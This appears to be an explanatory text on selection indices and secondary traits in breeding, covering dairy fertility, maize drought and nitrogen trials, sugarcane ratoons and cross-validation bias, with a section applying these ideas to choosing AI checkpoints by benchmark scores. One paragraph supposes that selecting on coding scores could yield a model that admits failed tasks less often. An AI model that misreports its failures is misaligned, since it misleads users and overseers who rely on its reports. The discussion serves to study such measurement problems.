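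In *Different goals, common ground*, Berry, Miglior and colleagues (2026) asked 21 countries how they weight the traits in their dairy indices. Of these, 38% relied only on economic values, 29% relied only on desired gains, and the rest mixed the two. Berry and colleagues consider economic values easier to defend and desired gains easier to explain. Desired gains also let a country protect traits with little monetary value, such as welfare.

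Minimum standards are simpler still. The breeder rejects every candidate that falls below a set level in any trait, however good its other traits are. If two traits are uncorrelated, equally heritable and equally valuable, keeping only the plants above the median in both leaves a quarter of them and gains 11% less than an index that keeps the same share. With five such traits, the breeder keeps only one plant in 32 and gains 21% less than with the index. However, the breeder needs no covariances and can discard candidates before paying for the expensive measurements. A minimum is also the right rule when the value of a trait collapses below some level, which a weighted sum cannot express.

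### Forty years of dairy cattle

Breeders have kept livestock records long enough to show what happens when a trait gets no weight. From 1964 to 2004, the average yearly milk yield of a US Holstein cow rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms. By 2004, a cow also took about 30 days longer to conceive. Better feeding, larger herds or busier farmers might have caused either change.

From 1964, the University of Minnesota kept one line of Holsteins unselected and continuously selected another for milk, managing both the same way. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that milk yield and fertility stayed level in the unselected line, while in the selected line yield rose and fertility fell, as they did nationally. Management therefore cannot be the main reason for the decline in fertility. Ma and colleagues also compared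 the genomes. Across all the DNA markers they tested, effects on milk yield and on pregnancy rate were negatively correlated, and the correlation was stronger in the selected regions that contain known fertility genes.

*Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* says that, in hindsight, breeders were wrong to expect management to make up for any genetic loss of fertility. Fertility was also hard to select for because the usual US measure, daughter pregnancy rate, has a heritability of only about 4%. This rate is the percentage of non-pregnant cows that conceive in each 21-day period. In *Unintended consequences of selection for increased production on the health and welfare of livestock*, van Marle-Köster and Visser (2021) describe a general pattern in which growth and milk improve quickly because they are easy to record and fairly heritable, while traits that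 are costly to record get neglected. In beef cattle, selection for muscle has favored gene variants that also cause difficult births and lower calf survival.

Norway added fertility to its dairy cattle selection index in 1972, Israel in 2000 and the United States in 2003. In *Fertility and calving ease in Net Merit*, VanRaden and Seykora (2003) gave daughter pregnancy rate 7% of the total emphasis in the main US index. *Genetic differences in fertility among U.S. dairy cattle breeds*, in the trade magazine Ag Proud, reports that Holstein fertility fell by about 7 percentage points between 1960 and 2000 and stopped falling once the indices included fertility.

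The evidence for this recovery is weaker than the evidence for the decline, because nobody kept a comparison line. The new US formula had a correlation of 0.98 with the old one among recent bulls, so it can't have changed many decisions at first. *Genomic selection and reproductive efficiency in dairy cattle* gives some of the credit to longevity, which US breeders began selecting for in 1994, and some to programs that synchronize ovulation before insemination. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* notes that observed pregnancy rates rose more after 2000 than their genetic component did, so management must have helped a good deal. Genes still made a difference, since among first-time mothers in the same herds and breeding program, the quarter with the best genomic prediction conceived 30 days sooner than the quarter with the worst.

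Even the direction of the US genetic trend in daughter pregnancy rate depends on the model. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), which publishes the US evaluations, revised its model to allow for how long each herd waits after calving before breeding its cows again. According to CDCB (2026), this revision changed the trend from downward to upward.

The Israeli pattern was the opposite of the American one. Weller, Gershoni and Ezra (2022), in *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production in the Age of Genomics*, measured conception as 100 divided by the number of inseminations a cow needed. Average genetic merit on this scale was about a point lower in 2000 than in 1981, then rose by 2.9 points by 2018. But the observed average fell from 55.6 among cows born in 1983 to 46.5 among those born in 2018. Putting fertility in the index seems to have improved the cows' genetic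 merit while something else made them less fertile, so a breeder who looked only at pregnancies would have concluded that the index had failed.

### Intended and realized weights

A trait in the index can also improve less than its weight suggests. The German Holstein index used until 2021 gave milk 45% of the weight, but milk accounted for only about 28% of the genetic trend. Maternal calving ability had 3% of the weight and 8% of the trend. In *How economic weights translate into genetic and phenotypic progress, and vice versa*, Simianer, Heise and colleagues (2023) had predicted roughly this from the index equations. Response depends on the correlations between traits and on how accurately each is known, as well as on the weights, which is also why the wheat breeder above got no gain in yield. When the weight of one trait was raised slightly, on average only half of the resulting change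 was in that trait, and for milk the figure was 21%.

They then worked backwards from the observed genetic trend to find the economic weights that would have produced it if breeders had followed an index exactly. The implied weight was 75% higher than the official one for fertility, only 70% of the official one for longevity, and negative for maternal calving ability.

Calving ability improved, but less than selection on the correlated traits should have made it improve, so only a negative weight reproduces the result. Simianer and colleagues suggest several explanations: breeders can see each bull's separate scores and often prefer good-looking cows, infertile cows leave fewer offspring whatever the index, and the assumed correlations may be wrong. If the correlations are wrong, the implied weights are weak evidence of what breeders wanted.

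Japanese records also suggest that breeders' preferences played a part. For 1993 to 2012, *Selection on milk production and conformation traits during the last two decades* reports that the intended ratio of gains in production to gains in body conformation was 0.73 to 0.27, while the realized ratio was 0.56 to 0.44. In Israel, too, fertility and longevity improved more than predicted from the index, and production traits improved less.

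Adding a neglected trait to an index can do more than raising the weight of one already in it. When the German index changed in 2021, the weight on fertility fell from 10% to 7%, but the expected gain in fertility rose. The new index included direct health traits, which have a genetic correlation of 0.41 with fertility.

### Whether faster selection means faster losses

Genomic selection predicts breeding values from thousands of DNA markers, so breeders can choose bulls before any of their daughters give milk. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* (Wiggans and Carrillo, 2022) reports that it raised the annual gain in lifetime merit in the US from $40 to $85.

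Misztal and Lourenco (2024), in *Potential negative effects of genomic selection*, argue that genomic selection can also speed up losses in traits the index leaves out, because correlated responses accelerate along with direct ones. Markers help most where there are many records, and those are mostly of production. In their slides, *Positive and Negative Impacts of Genomic Selection*, they estimate that cattle breeders have about one fertility record for every performance record, pig breeders one for every 15 and breeders of laying hens one for every 200. In their pig example, the gain per generation is 0.65 standard deviations in growth and 0.02 in the number of piglets born dead. Farmers used to make up for declining health with better housing and care, but they may not keep up at the new pace.

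The theory is sound, but the evidence of actual harm is thin so far. The slides list declining sow survival, worse feet and legs in beef cattle and other problems, all from informal industry reports. *Estimation of heritabilities and genetic correlations by time slices using predictivity* cites one commercial pig population in which, over a few years of genomic selection, the heritability of growth halved and its correlation with a fitness trait became 50% more antagonistic. An index based on the old covariances would then use the wrong values for both. In a simulation, *Genetic parameters via predictivity in large populations under strong genomic selection* found that fitness deteriorated when breeders selected only on production, but the simulation made fitness depend more on production in each generation. In Israel, the correlation between protein yield and conception stayed at about −0.38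 across three periods up to 2016, but genomic selection began there only in 2015, so these data barely test its effect. Misztal and Lourenco say that fitness traits can improve under genomic selection if breeders record them widely.

### Indices for AI models

The Smith-Hazel formula, like the formula for a correlated response, applies to finished checkpoints if the lasting part of each benchmark score replaces the genetic value. The developer still needs a stated goal, a weight for each part of that goal, and covariances estimated from candidates like those being compared.

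The breeding goal may be the hardest of these. *Defining valid breeding goals for animal breeds* calls a goal valid if selecting toward it makes the breed more suitable for its future purposes. Profit is a valid goal only if owners want nothing but income and prices reflect what consumers want. An AI developer who used revenue or hours of use as the goal would make the same two assumptions.

Composite benchmark scores mostly don't weight traits by their importance to a goal. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, merges many benchmarks into one scale by fitting a statistical model in which each AI model has a single capability and each benchmark has its own difficulty and sensitivity to that capability. A benchmark's influence therefore depends on the pattern of scores. The index is designed for comparing models that took different tests and following progress over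 time, and is less suitable for choosing a model for a particular job. If honest reporting of failed tasks varies independently of general capability, it would have little influence on such a scale, however much users care about it.

A proper index is hard to build because the covariances are hard to estimate. An index of ten benchmarks for one target needs 55 variances and covariances among the scores and ten more covariances with the target, so somebody has to measure the target on at least some of the candidates. Twelve checkpoints are far too few to estimate all of these, and with twelve or more benchmarks, the *P* estimated from twelve checkpoints has no inverse. Adding up scaled scores is then a reasonable substitute if all the benchmarks are evidence of the same target, as in the first example, but a poor one if the developer wants things that conflict. In the wheat example, equal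 weights would raise protein by 0.29 and yield by only 0.13.

Better measurement may also matter more than better weights. National dairy indices rank the same bulls differently, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.87. For milk traits, Berry and colleagues applied each country's economic values to a single set of genetic evaluations, and the average correlation between the rankings rose from 0.76 to 0.92, so most of the disagreement had come from the evaluations. Two teams that disagree about how to weight coding against writing might likewise agree more if they used the same tests.

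Even a single round of selection can worsen a trait that has no weight in the index. Suppose a developer picks the best of twelve checkpoints on a coding benchmark with a reliability of 0.8, and coding has a true correlation of −0.3 with how often the model admits that a task has failed. If that rate has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points among the checkpoints, the expected loss is about 2.2 points, and the developer won't notice it unless they measure the rate. Holstein fertility fell as far as it did because each generation inherited the previous one's losses.

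A restricted index keeps a trait constant on average over many selected parents, but a developer who releases one model cares about that model. It's simpler to test the finalists and reject any that fall below a minimum standard. The test must be reliable, because a noisy one passes some bad candidates by luck, and passes more as the number of candidates grows.

Developers could also borrow the backward calculation. If a team has chosen checkpoints many times, it can record how far the chosen ones scored above the average on each benchmark, put those differences in a vector *S*, and calculate *P*⁻¹*S*. The result is proportional to the index weights the team was in effect using. A team that says it values honesty as much as coding might find that its choices gave honesty no weight, or a negative one.

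## Field experiments on secondary traits in maize and sugarcane

A maize plant carries its male flowers in a tassel at the top and its female flowers on an ear partway up the stem. Each potential grain on the ear grows a thread, the silk, which must catch pollen before the grain can form. The anthesis-silking interval is the delay between pollen shed (anthesis) and the appearance of the silks. Breeders measure it in days, from when half the plants in a plot are shedding pollen to when half have silks. The International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center (CIMMYT) in Mexico developed the interval as a secondary trait for yield under drought, and breeders have used it long enough to see where it stops helping.

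### Why drought delays the silks

Maize often loses two to three times as much yield from a water shortage at flowering as from one at other stages. Araus, Serret and Edmeades (2012), in *Phenotyping maize for adaptation to drought*, explain why the interval between pollen shed and silking reflects this damage. Drought hardly changes when the plant sheds pollen, but it slows silk growth. Around flowering the ear seems unable to draw on sugar stored in the stem, so it depends on what the leaves are making at the time. Drought reduces that supply, and the tassel, stem and roots compete for what is left. An ear that gets little of it grows slowly, and its silks come out late. A short interval under drought therefore indicates that the plant is directing growth to the ear.

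Late silks can also miss the pollen, but experiments suggest that the delay is largely a symptom rather than the main cause of the grain loss. When researchers put fresh pollen on the slow silks of drought-stressed plants, it fertilized most of the egg sacs, but many stopped developing two or three days later. Feeding sugar into the stem near the ear prevented much of the grain loss. Shortening the delay without improving the ear's food supply might therefore do little for yield. In *How drought affects the asynchrony between anthesis and silking*, Liu and Qin describe how altering the activity of a single gene in the developing ear reduces the delay under drought. A breeder would still have to weigh the grain to learn whether these plants yield more.

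### How closely the interval tracks yield

For tropical maize under drought at flowering, Araus and colleagues report correlations of about −0.4 to −0.7 between grain yield and the anthesis-silking interval, the time between pollen shed and silk emergence. A shorter interval goes with a higher yield. Few other secondary traits correlate as strongly with yield. The correlation is 0.3 to 0.5 for how long the leaves stay green and 0.2 to 0.4 for weight per kernel. Breeders can also record the interval two to three months before differences in yield appear.

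Much of this evidence comes from *The importance of the anthesis-silking interval in breeding for drought tolerance* (1997), in which Bolaños and Edmeades tested 3,509 inbred progenies from six populations in 50 yield trials. They grew the plants in the dry season and used irrigation to control the drought. They also measured traits that ought to show how well a plant keeps its water, such as leaf rolling and canopy temperature. Some of these traits were fairly heritable, but their correlations with yield were weak at best. A breeder who selected for one of them because it was heritable and seemed likely to help would have chosen the wrong secondary trait.

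The interval became more informative about yield when the breeders imposed drought, which also made yield harder to measure. Its genetic correlation with yield was weak when water was plentiful and approached −0.6 under severe drought. The heritability of yield fell from about 0.6 to about 0.4 in the driest trials, while the genetic variance of the interval increased.

Even so, these figures don't support selecting on the interval alone. With a yield heritability of 0.4 and a genetic correlation of −0.6, the interval would need a heritability of 1.11 to match direct selection at equal intensity, and heritability cannot exceed 1. *Drought tolerance in maize* (2013) reports a similar result from a trial of 238 maize lines in Minnesota. None of the secondary traits, which were the interval, leaf senescence, chlorophyll content and yield with adequate water, had a higher predicted efficiency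 than direct selection for yield under drought, but selection on DNA markers did, with a predicted efficiency of 1.24.

Chapman and Edmeades (1999), in *Selection improves drought tolerance in tropical maize populations*, found a much stronger correlation of −0.89 between yield and the interval under drought, but they were comparing successive cycles of selection, along with some check varieties. Breeders had raised yield and shortened the interval over the same cycles, so the two traits would correlate across cycles even if they were only loosely related among the plants of one generation. A breeder choosing within a generation should use the lower figures.

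### What selection gained

The CIMMYT breeders withheld irrigation at flowering during the dry season and selected for up to eight cycles. Bänziger, Pandey and colleagues report in *Recurrent selection under managed drought stress improves grain yields in tropical maize* that the breeders used an index to select for higher yield, a shorter interval between pollen shed and silking, fewer barren plants, later leaf senescence, smaller tassels and more upright leaves. They also grew the plants with full irrigation to make sure yield potential did not fall.

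Araus and colleagues report average gains per cycle of about 100 kg of grain per hectare under severe drought, and a reduction of 1.1 days in the interval between pollen shed and silking. In one population, the weight of the upper ear at flowering more than doubled over eight cycles, while tassels, stems and roots grew less. Chapman and Edmeades report a yield gain under drought of 12.6% per cycle. Because the breeders selected on yield as well as on the interval, these gains cannot be credited to the secondary trait alone.

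An experiment in Algeria comes closer to separating the two. In *Response to Selection for Reduced Anthesis-Silking Interval in Four Algerian Maize Populations*, Benchikh-Lehocine, Revilla and colleagues (2021) selected for a short interval and a vigorous appearance over three cycles, without using yield. In each cycle they kept the best 20% of about 250 plants and crossed them in pairs. They did this for each population once with full irrigation and once under drought, then grew all the generations side by side.

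Under drought, the interval became shorter in all eight selected lines, by 0.55 to 0.79 days per cycle. Yield under drought changed by between −0.02 and +0.06 tonnes per hectare per cycle, with standard errors of 0.04, so none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. One line showed a significant yield gain with full irrigation, but one in eight comparisons could easily be luck. The average yield change under drought was about 3% of the starting yield per cycle, a quarter of the CIMMYT figure. The populations and climates differ, and three cycles are few, but the comparison suggests that much of the gain at CIMMYT came from selecting on yield itself.

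The Algerian averages also suggest why the response was small. The interval under drought was 4.4 days before selection, 2.5 days after one cycle and 2.2 days after three. Average yield rose from 0.73 to 0.84 tonnes per hectare in the first cycle and was 0.79 after the third. Araus and colleagues consider the interval most useful for selection when it exceeds three days. The average was already below that after the first cycle, so the breeders may have been selecting mostly on measurement error from then on.

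### From the nursery to the farm

A dry-season nursery is itself a proxy, since most farmers grow maize in the rainy season. Araus and colleagues describe a test in which breeders grew maize from several selection cycles at other tropical sites in the normal summer season, and 83% of the gains at the selection site carried over. CIMMYT later compared hybrids from similar drought-selection programs with commercial hybrids in southern and eastern Africa. The CIMMYT hybrids yielded 17% more on average where yields were below 3 tonnes per hectare, but only 4% more where yields were between 6 and 9 tonnes.

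Such carry-over is not guaranteed, because genotype-by-environment interaction is common in these traits. *Multienvironment multilocus association mapping reveals genomic regions for drought-related traits* (Anoni, Dias and colleagues, 2026) reports trials of 310 hybrids at two Brazilian sites over two years, with and without full irrigation. Drought halved yield and lengthened the interval by about two days. The trials revealed 179 associations between DNA markers and traits such as yield, height and the interval, and for 93% of them the size or direction of the marker's effect depended on the environment. A change in size alone need not reorder the candidates, so the 93% overstates how often a breeder would choose differently. But marker effects estimated in one trial still poorly predict those in another with a different water supply.

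### What went wrong and what wore out

Selection for a short interval sometimes caused a sharp increase in male-sterile plants, which produce no usable pollen. Araus and colleagues do not give a cause. Fox (2017), in *A single point mutation in Ms44 results in dominant male sterility*, found that plants made male-sterile by one mutation grow less tassel and more ear. Selection for ear growth could favor such plants, but Fox did not study selection for a short interval, so this is only a possible explanation. Measuring the interval cannot reveal the problem in a field, where the remaining plants must supply all the pollen.

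Highly selected plants have ears with fewer spikelets, the structures that bear the grains. This helps each spikelet develop under drought, but Araus and colleagues warn that it may limit yield when water is plentiful, unless the plant grows a second ear.

Measurement error matters more as the trait improves, because the interval between pollen shed and silking gets shorter. Breeders scoring many plots by eye typically get each flowering date right to within a day, so the interval can be wrong by two days. An error of that size matters less when intervals range up to eight days than when most are close to zero. *Identification of QTL for Early Vigor and Stay-Green Conferring Tolerance to Drought* (Trachsel, Sun and colleagues, 2016) reports that in one population the heritability of the interval was 0.50 under drought but 0.11 with full irrigation, when silks appeared slightly before the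 pollen.

Trachsel and colleagues crossed an elite line with two lines from CIMMYT's drought-selected populations, so their material had already been shaped by earlier selection. Under drought, the estimated intervals of the middle half of families in each population spanned less than 0.3 days. In one population, the genetic correlation between the interval and yield was −0.31 under drought and +0.32 with full irrigation. If the positive estimate is right, selecting for a short interval under irrigation would lower yield there, but the estimate is uncertain because the interval was barely heritable with full irrigation. In the other population, the correlations were only 0.02 and 0.11.

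Even under drought, the interval was no longer a good substitute for yield. In the population with the correlation of −0.31, the heritabilities were 0.50 for the interval and 0.36 for yield, so selecting on the interval would improve yield only 0.37 times as much as selecting on yield directly at the same intensity. In an early article, Bolaños and Edmeades put the genetic correlation close to −1 in several stress situations, with yield falling by about 10% for each extra day of delay. Araus and colleagues write that continued selection changes genetic correlations, so breeders must re-estimate them. The weaker recent correlations are consistent with this, but they come from different populations, and the early estimates may have been too strong.

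Trachsel and colleagues proposed replacing the interval with early vigor, which they measured with a light sensor that responds to green leaf cover. Its genetic correlation with yield was between 0.96 and 1.00 in both populations, with and without drought. Estimates this close to the upper limit are suspect, but the measured correlations, from 0.53 to 0.73, were also far stronger than those of the interval. Unlike the interval, early vigor still varied, and its correlation with yield kept the same sign in wet and dry trials.

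### Maize without fertilizer

Bänziger and Lafitte (1997), in *Efficiency of secondary traits for improving maize for low-nitrogen target environments*, also tested the same traits under nitrogen shortage. They analyzed 19 CIMMYT experiments in which the maize received no nitrogen fertilizer. The table gives the traits' average heritabilities and genetic correlations with yield. The last column uses those averages to roughly calculate relative efficiency at equal intensity, assuming the breeder selects in whichever direction raises yield.

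| Trait | Heritability | Genetic correlation with yield | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain yield | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ears per plant | 0.44 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Anthesis-silking interval | 0.52 | −0.47 | 0.50 |
| Leaf senescence | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Leaf chlorophyll | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

Bänziger and Lafitte did the full calculation for each experiment and found that, in most of them, selecting directly for yield worked better than selecting for any single secondary trait.

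Combining all the traits, including yield, in a Smith-Hazel index raised the predicted gain by 14% on average over selection for yield alone. Leaf chlorophyll, and sometimes the interval, indicated which plots had better growing conditions. An index can use such a trait to correct yields for soil differences, even if the trait reveals little about the genes. The 14% is a prediction, so the actual gain is probably smaller.

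Actual selection has also worked under low nitrogen, though yield was again one of the selected traits. *Maize population improvement for low soil N* (Lafitte and Bänziger, 1997) reports five cycles of selection on yield and several secondary traits together. Yield rose by 84 kg per hectare per year at low nitrogen and by 120 kg at high nitrogen, so the breeders improved tolerance of poor soil without losing yield on good soil.

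A later experiment used doubled-haploid lines, which breeders make fully inbred in one step by doubling a single set of chromosomes. In lines from five crosses, *Efficiency of indirect selection for grain yield in maize* (2020) found that severe nitrogen shortage reduced the genetic variance of yield by 63%, while the variance of flowering date and plant height increased. Most secondary traits were more heritable than yield. Even so, when the aim was yield on poor soil, selecting for yield under low nitrogen was more efficient than selecting for yield under good conditions. Yield on good soil was therefore itself a secondary trait. As in the older experiments, an index of secondary traits could improve on selection for yield alone. The value of individual traits is less settled, as Badu-Apraku, Akinwale and colleagues (2012) describe contradictory reports on whether the interval and ears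 per plant reliably indicate low-nitrogen tolerance.

### First crops and later crops of sugarcane

Sugarcane is a clonal crop, grown from pieces of stem. After the first harvest, the stubble grows back to produce further crops called ratoons. A variety should yield well in both the first crop and the ratoons, but each ratoon adds about a year to a trial, so breeders would like to know whether they can select on the first crop alone.

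*Genotype × environment interactions in sugarcane* (Jackson, 1992) examined two series of Australian trials, each at four locations, with a first crop and two ratoons. At most locations the genetic correlation in sugar yield between the first crop and the ratoons was above 0.65. Selecting on the first crop to improve ratoon yield had an average relative efficiency of 0.67, meaning it achieved about two-thirds of the gain from selecting directly on ratoon yield.

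Yet when Jackson judged the selected clones by their yields across other environments, waiting for the ratoons usually increased the gain only slightly or not at all. One likely reason is that location mattered more than the age of the crop. In related work in north Queensland, Jackson and Hogarth found that groups of clones ranked similarly from crop to crop within most sites, but quite differently between some sites. Jackson therefore suggested testing only the first crop in the early stages and spending the savings on more sites, replicates or clones.

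In one series, 11 of the 15 clones with the best averages over all crops were also among the top 15 in the first crop. In the other series, 12 of the 15 were. Some of this agreement is automatic because the average includes the first crop.

*Shortening the sugarcane breeding cycle at early selection stages* found a less favorable result in historical selection records. When it applied the usual selection threshold to each crop separately, more than half the clones that passed in the first crop failed in the ratoons. A failure rate this high can occur even when results are moderately correlated between crops. If two measurements have a correlation of 0.6 and the breeder keeps the top fifth on each, about half the clones chosen on the first will miss the cut on the second, many of them narrowly. The records also came from later stages of selection, after breeders had discarded the weaker clones.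 Jackson had warned that his advice might fail in such groups, because the genetic variance and the correlations between crops would be smaller.

### The breeders' requirements, applied to benchmarks

Araus and colleagues list six requirements for a useful secondary trait. Most are also on the checklist for drought-tolerant rice, but the requirements for a causal link and for small plots are new. Each has a counterpart for benchmarks.

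*A secondary trait must be genetically correlated with yield in the target environment, and the link must be causal.* In maize, the interval between pollen shed and silking is informative about yield in dry fields but not in wet ones. Similarly, a test of how well models handle very long documents may be a good guide for a law firm but useless for people who ask short questions. A developer choosing once among finished models can rely on a stable correlation, whatever its cause, but knowing the cause helps in judging whether the correlation will survive a change in tasks or training.

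A secondary trait must be less affected by the environment than yield, and so more heritable. Likewise, a benchmark should rank models more consistently than a direct trial with users would, even when the wording of questions or the software tools change. A small advantage is not enough, as the interval in the low-nitrogen trials showed.

*A secondary trait must vary genetically.* A saturated benchmark, on which every candidate scores near the maximum, varies too little to be useful for selection, as does the anthesis-silking interval in highly selected maize. Breeders restored some of the interval's variation by imposing a drought, and a developer can try harder questions. The harder test needs its own check against the target, because drought changed the interval's correlation with yield as well as its spread.

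*A secondary trait must not be associated with poor yields in good conditions.* If a developer selects for success on difficult problems, the winning model could spend a long time on every request, which would leave users with simple questions worse off. The CIMMYT breeders used irrigated nurseries to guard against this kind of loss, and a developer could use a separate test on ordinary requests.

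Breeders must be able to measure a secondary trait quickly, reliably and more cheaply than yield. The anthesis-silking interval in maize may not meet this requirement, since someone has to visit the plots every day during flowering. Araus and colleagues suggest that counting barren plants at harvest is probably cheaper if the drought has been severe enough. Automatically graded AI benchmarks usually meet the equivalent requirement, but those that need expert graders may not.

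A secondary trait must be measurable on single plants or very small plots, preferably without destroying the plants. *Selection of Sugarcane Clones in Small Plots* compared single-row plots with the middle rows of six-row plots. The genetic correlation between them was 0.91 for sugar content but only 0.49 for cane yield, because neighboring clones compete for light and soil. The AI counterpart of a small plot is a shortened benchmark. Shortening can likewise distort the results for some skills more than others, so developers should check each shortened benchmark against the full version. Running a benchmark does not destroy the model, but the benchmark can become useless for testing later models if its questions leak into their training data.

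A secondary trait that meets these requirements at one time may not meet them later. The interval met most of them in the 1980s but far fewer in the material that Trachsel and colleagues tested. A developer who relies on a correlation between a benchmark and real use should therefore measure that correlation again on the current candidates, especially after using the benchmark to choose their predecessors.

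## Simulations of how breeders validate a secondary trait

Breeders would ideally test how well a secondary trait predicts yield by comparing its predictions with each line's genetic value. Nobody can observe that value, so they use measured yield. If they measure the trait and yield on the same plants, shared error can distort the comparison. For instance, a damp corner of a field can make plants look greener from a drone and weigh more at harvest.

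Breeders usually test predictions by cross-validation. They fit a statistical model to some of the lines, use it to predict the yields of the others, and correlate those predictions with the measured yields. A model that has merely memorized its data does badly on this test, but the test doesn't detect error shared by greenness and yield, because the damp corner affects both in the test plots too.

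### How shared error distorts accuracy

Measured yield is noisy, so even a perfect prediction of genetic value would correlate imperfectly with it. Breeders usually correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of yield's heritability. Montesinos-López, Runcie and colleagues (2021) derive this correction in *Multi-trait genomic-enabled prediction enhances accuracy in multi-year wheat breeding trials*. A prediction's covariance with measured yield is the sum of its covariances with the genetic and error parts of yield. If the covariance with the error part is zero, dividing by the square root of heritability gives the prediction's accuracy, meaning its correlation with genetic value. That covariance is zero when the prediction uses only data from other plants, but it may not be when the prediction uses a measurement from the same plot.

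In the earlier example, the heritabilities are 0.2 for the target and 0.6 for the secondary trait, and the genetic correlation is 0.6. The secondary trait's true accuracy is 0.6 × √0.6, or 0.46, regardless of how the two traits' errors are correlated. The table shows what the breeder would calculate.

| Correlation between errors | Correlation between measurements | Accuracy after the usual correction | True accuracy |
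|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.13 | −0.29 | 0.46 |
| −0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 1.22 | 0.46 |

An accuracy of 1.22 is impossible, so the breeder would know something was wrong. The 0.84 is more dangerous because it looks like an excellent result. A breeder who saw −0.29 would select in the wrong direction. A worthless trait can also pass validation. With a genetic correlation of zero and an error correlation of 0.6, its corrected accuracy is 0.76.

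The distortion is greatest when the target has low heritability. An error correlation of 0.6 inflates the accuracy by 0.76 when the target's heritability is 0.2, but would inflate it by 0.31 if the heritability were 0.6.

### What ordinary cross-validation concluded

Runcie and Cheng (2019), in *Pitfalls and Remedies for Cross Validation with Multi-trait Genomic Prediction Methods*, simulated the problem, which let them compare each prediction with the true genetic value. They generated artificial pairs of traits using the genetic relationships among 803 lines from a real wheat breeding program. With the target's heritability at 0.2, they ran 500 simulations for each of 42 combinations of two heritabilities for the secondary trait (0.2 and 0.6), three genetic correlations (0, 0.3 and 0.6) and seven error correlations from −0.6 to 0.6. The pattern was similar when the target's heritability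 was 0.6.

In each run they fitted models to 90% of the lines and predicted the rest. The yield-only model used DNA markers and the training lines' yields. The two-trait model also used the secondary trait, including its values for the test lines, much as a breeder would use a drone picture of unharvested plots.

True accuracies were mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The two-trait model was much better whenever the genetic correlation was high, regardless of the error correlation. It was slightly worse when both correlations were low, because it had more covariances to estimate from the same data.

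Cross-validation against measured yield overstated the accuracy of the two-trait model when the genetic and error correlations were both large and had the same sign, and badly understated it when they had opposite signs. In some cases with opposite signs, a breeder who relied on cross-validation would have picked the better model in fewer than 10% of the runs, compared with about 50% for a random choice. Testing more lines would not solve this, because it makes a biased estimate more precise without removing the bias.

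These failures matter because, as Runcie and Cheng note, theory predicts that a secondary trait helps most when the two correlations are large and opposite. A breeder could therefore reject the method in the cases where it would help most.

They also derived that the bias is proportional to the product of the estimated genetic covariance and the error covariance. A model that separates genetic from non-genetic covariance gives little weight to a trait with no genetic link to yield, so the worthless trait in the example above would do little harm. A model that simply regresses yield on the secondary trait does not reduce the trait's weight in this way.

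The problem does not arise if the model uses the secondary trait only in the training lines, or if breeders measure the two traits on different plants. In both cases, cross-validation compares the model fairly with the yield-only model. Arouisse, Theeuwen and colleagues (2021) rely on this when they compare methods on real data in *Improving Genomic Prediction Using High-Dimensional Secondary Phenotypes*. The correlation with measured values is still a biased estimate of accuracy, but the bias is probably the same for every method. Shared error also does not matter if the measured outcome is itself the target. For example, a doctor who predicts whether a patient will fall ill wants the prediction to include the effects of the patient's surroundings.

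Averaging each line's plots before the analysis reduces noise, but if the averages for both traits come from the same plots, their remaining errors are still correlated.

### Three remedies

Runcie and Cheng tested three ways to get a better estimate. In one, they estimated the genetic correlation between the predictions and yield among the test lines, using how the lines were related to separate genetic effects from errors, and multiplied it by the square root of the predictions' heritability. This takes many test lines, so they used half the lines for training and half for testing. The bias shrank, but the covariance estimates were so poor that, with opposite correlations, the breeder would still have chosen correctly less than half the time.

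Another remedy is to calculate the expected bias from the formula and subtract it. This was the most reliable of the three remedies in the simulations, and the rate of correct choices rarely fell below 50%. The corrected accuracies tended to be too high, again because of errors in the estimated covariances. With the true covariances, the correction was almost perfect. But the formula applies to only one family of linear models, so a breeder who uses a neural network can't rely on it.

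The last remedy changes the experiment so that the breeder measures the secondary trait on one plant and checks the prediction against the yield of a close relative grown in different conditions. The damp corner may have made the first plant greener, but it cannot have added to the yield of a relative grown elsewhere. Any remaining agreement should come from the genes the two plants share.

Clones and inbred lines are the best relatives for this purpose. Suppose every line in the worked example grows in two plots with independent errors, and the heritabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 refer to single plots. If the breeder takes the secondary trait from one plot and yield from the other, the expected correlation is 0.21 however strongly the errors are correlated within a plot. Dividing by √0.2 then gives the correct 0.46. The result is less precise because each reading uses half the data. In the simulations,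 this method gave slightly low accuracies and chose the better model fairly reliably, though a little less often than the bias correction did. A fair comparison also requires testing the yield-only model against the same second plots.

Ordinary relatives were much less useful. When Runcie and Cheng paired each test line with its nearest relative, the average relatedness was 0.38, and the check favored the wrong model in most settings. The relatives were too distant to add any information about a line's genetic merit beyond what the training lines already provided.

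Even using clones does not remove the effect of weather shared by two plots in the same field. A line that happens to suit that season may be greener and yield more in both plots. To exclude this effect, a breeder has to measure greenness and yield in different seasons or places.

Montesinos-López and colleagues applied the genetic-correlation estimate to six pairs of years from CIMMYT's wheat program. For the yield predictions of their multi-trait model, the estimate ranged from 0.12 below to 0.05 above the usual corrected accuracy. They recommend the new estimate but call for simulations, since real data do not show which figure is closer to the truth. These trials did not test the remedy for shared error, because the models received no secondary measurements from the test lines.

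In the same data, the usual correction even reversed a comparison between models. In the first pair of years, the correlation with measured yield was 0.56 for the yield-only model and 0.54 for the multi-trait model. After the correction, the multi-trait model was ahead, 0.60 to 0.59. These figures imply that the correction used a heritability of about 0.90 for the yield-only model and 0.81 for the multi-trait model, although both were predicting the same yields. Runcie and Cheng had advised using one heritability for all the models in a comparison.

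### Phenomic against genomic prediction

Phenomic prediction estimates a line's performance from images or light measurements of the plants or their grain, whereas genomic prediction uses DNA markers. Several studies have found phenomic prediction more accurate. In trials of 118 maize hybrids, *Temporal phenomic predictions from unoccupied aerial systems can outperform genomic predictions* reports an accuracy of 0.80 for one drone sensor and 0.71 for markers when predicting new hybrids in environments already in the data. In new environments, accuracy fell to 0.47 for the sensor and about 0.54 for markers. Shared error would produce such a reversal, but so would genotype-by-environment interaction that only the sensor detected.

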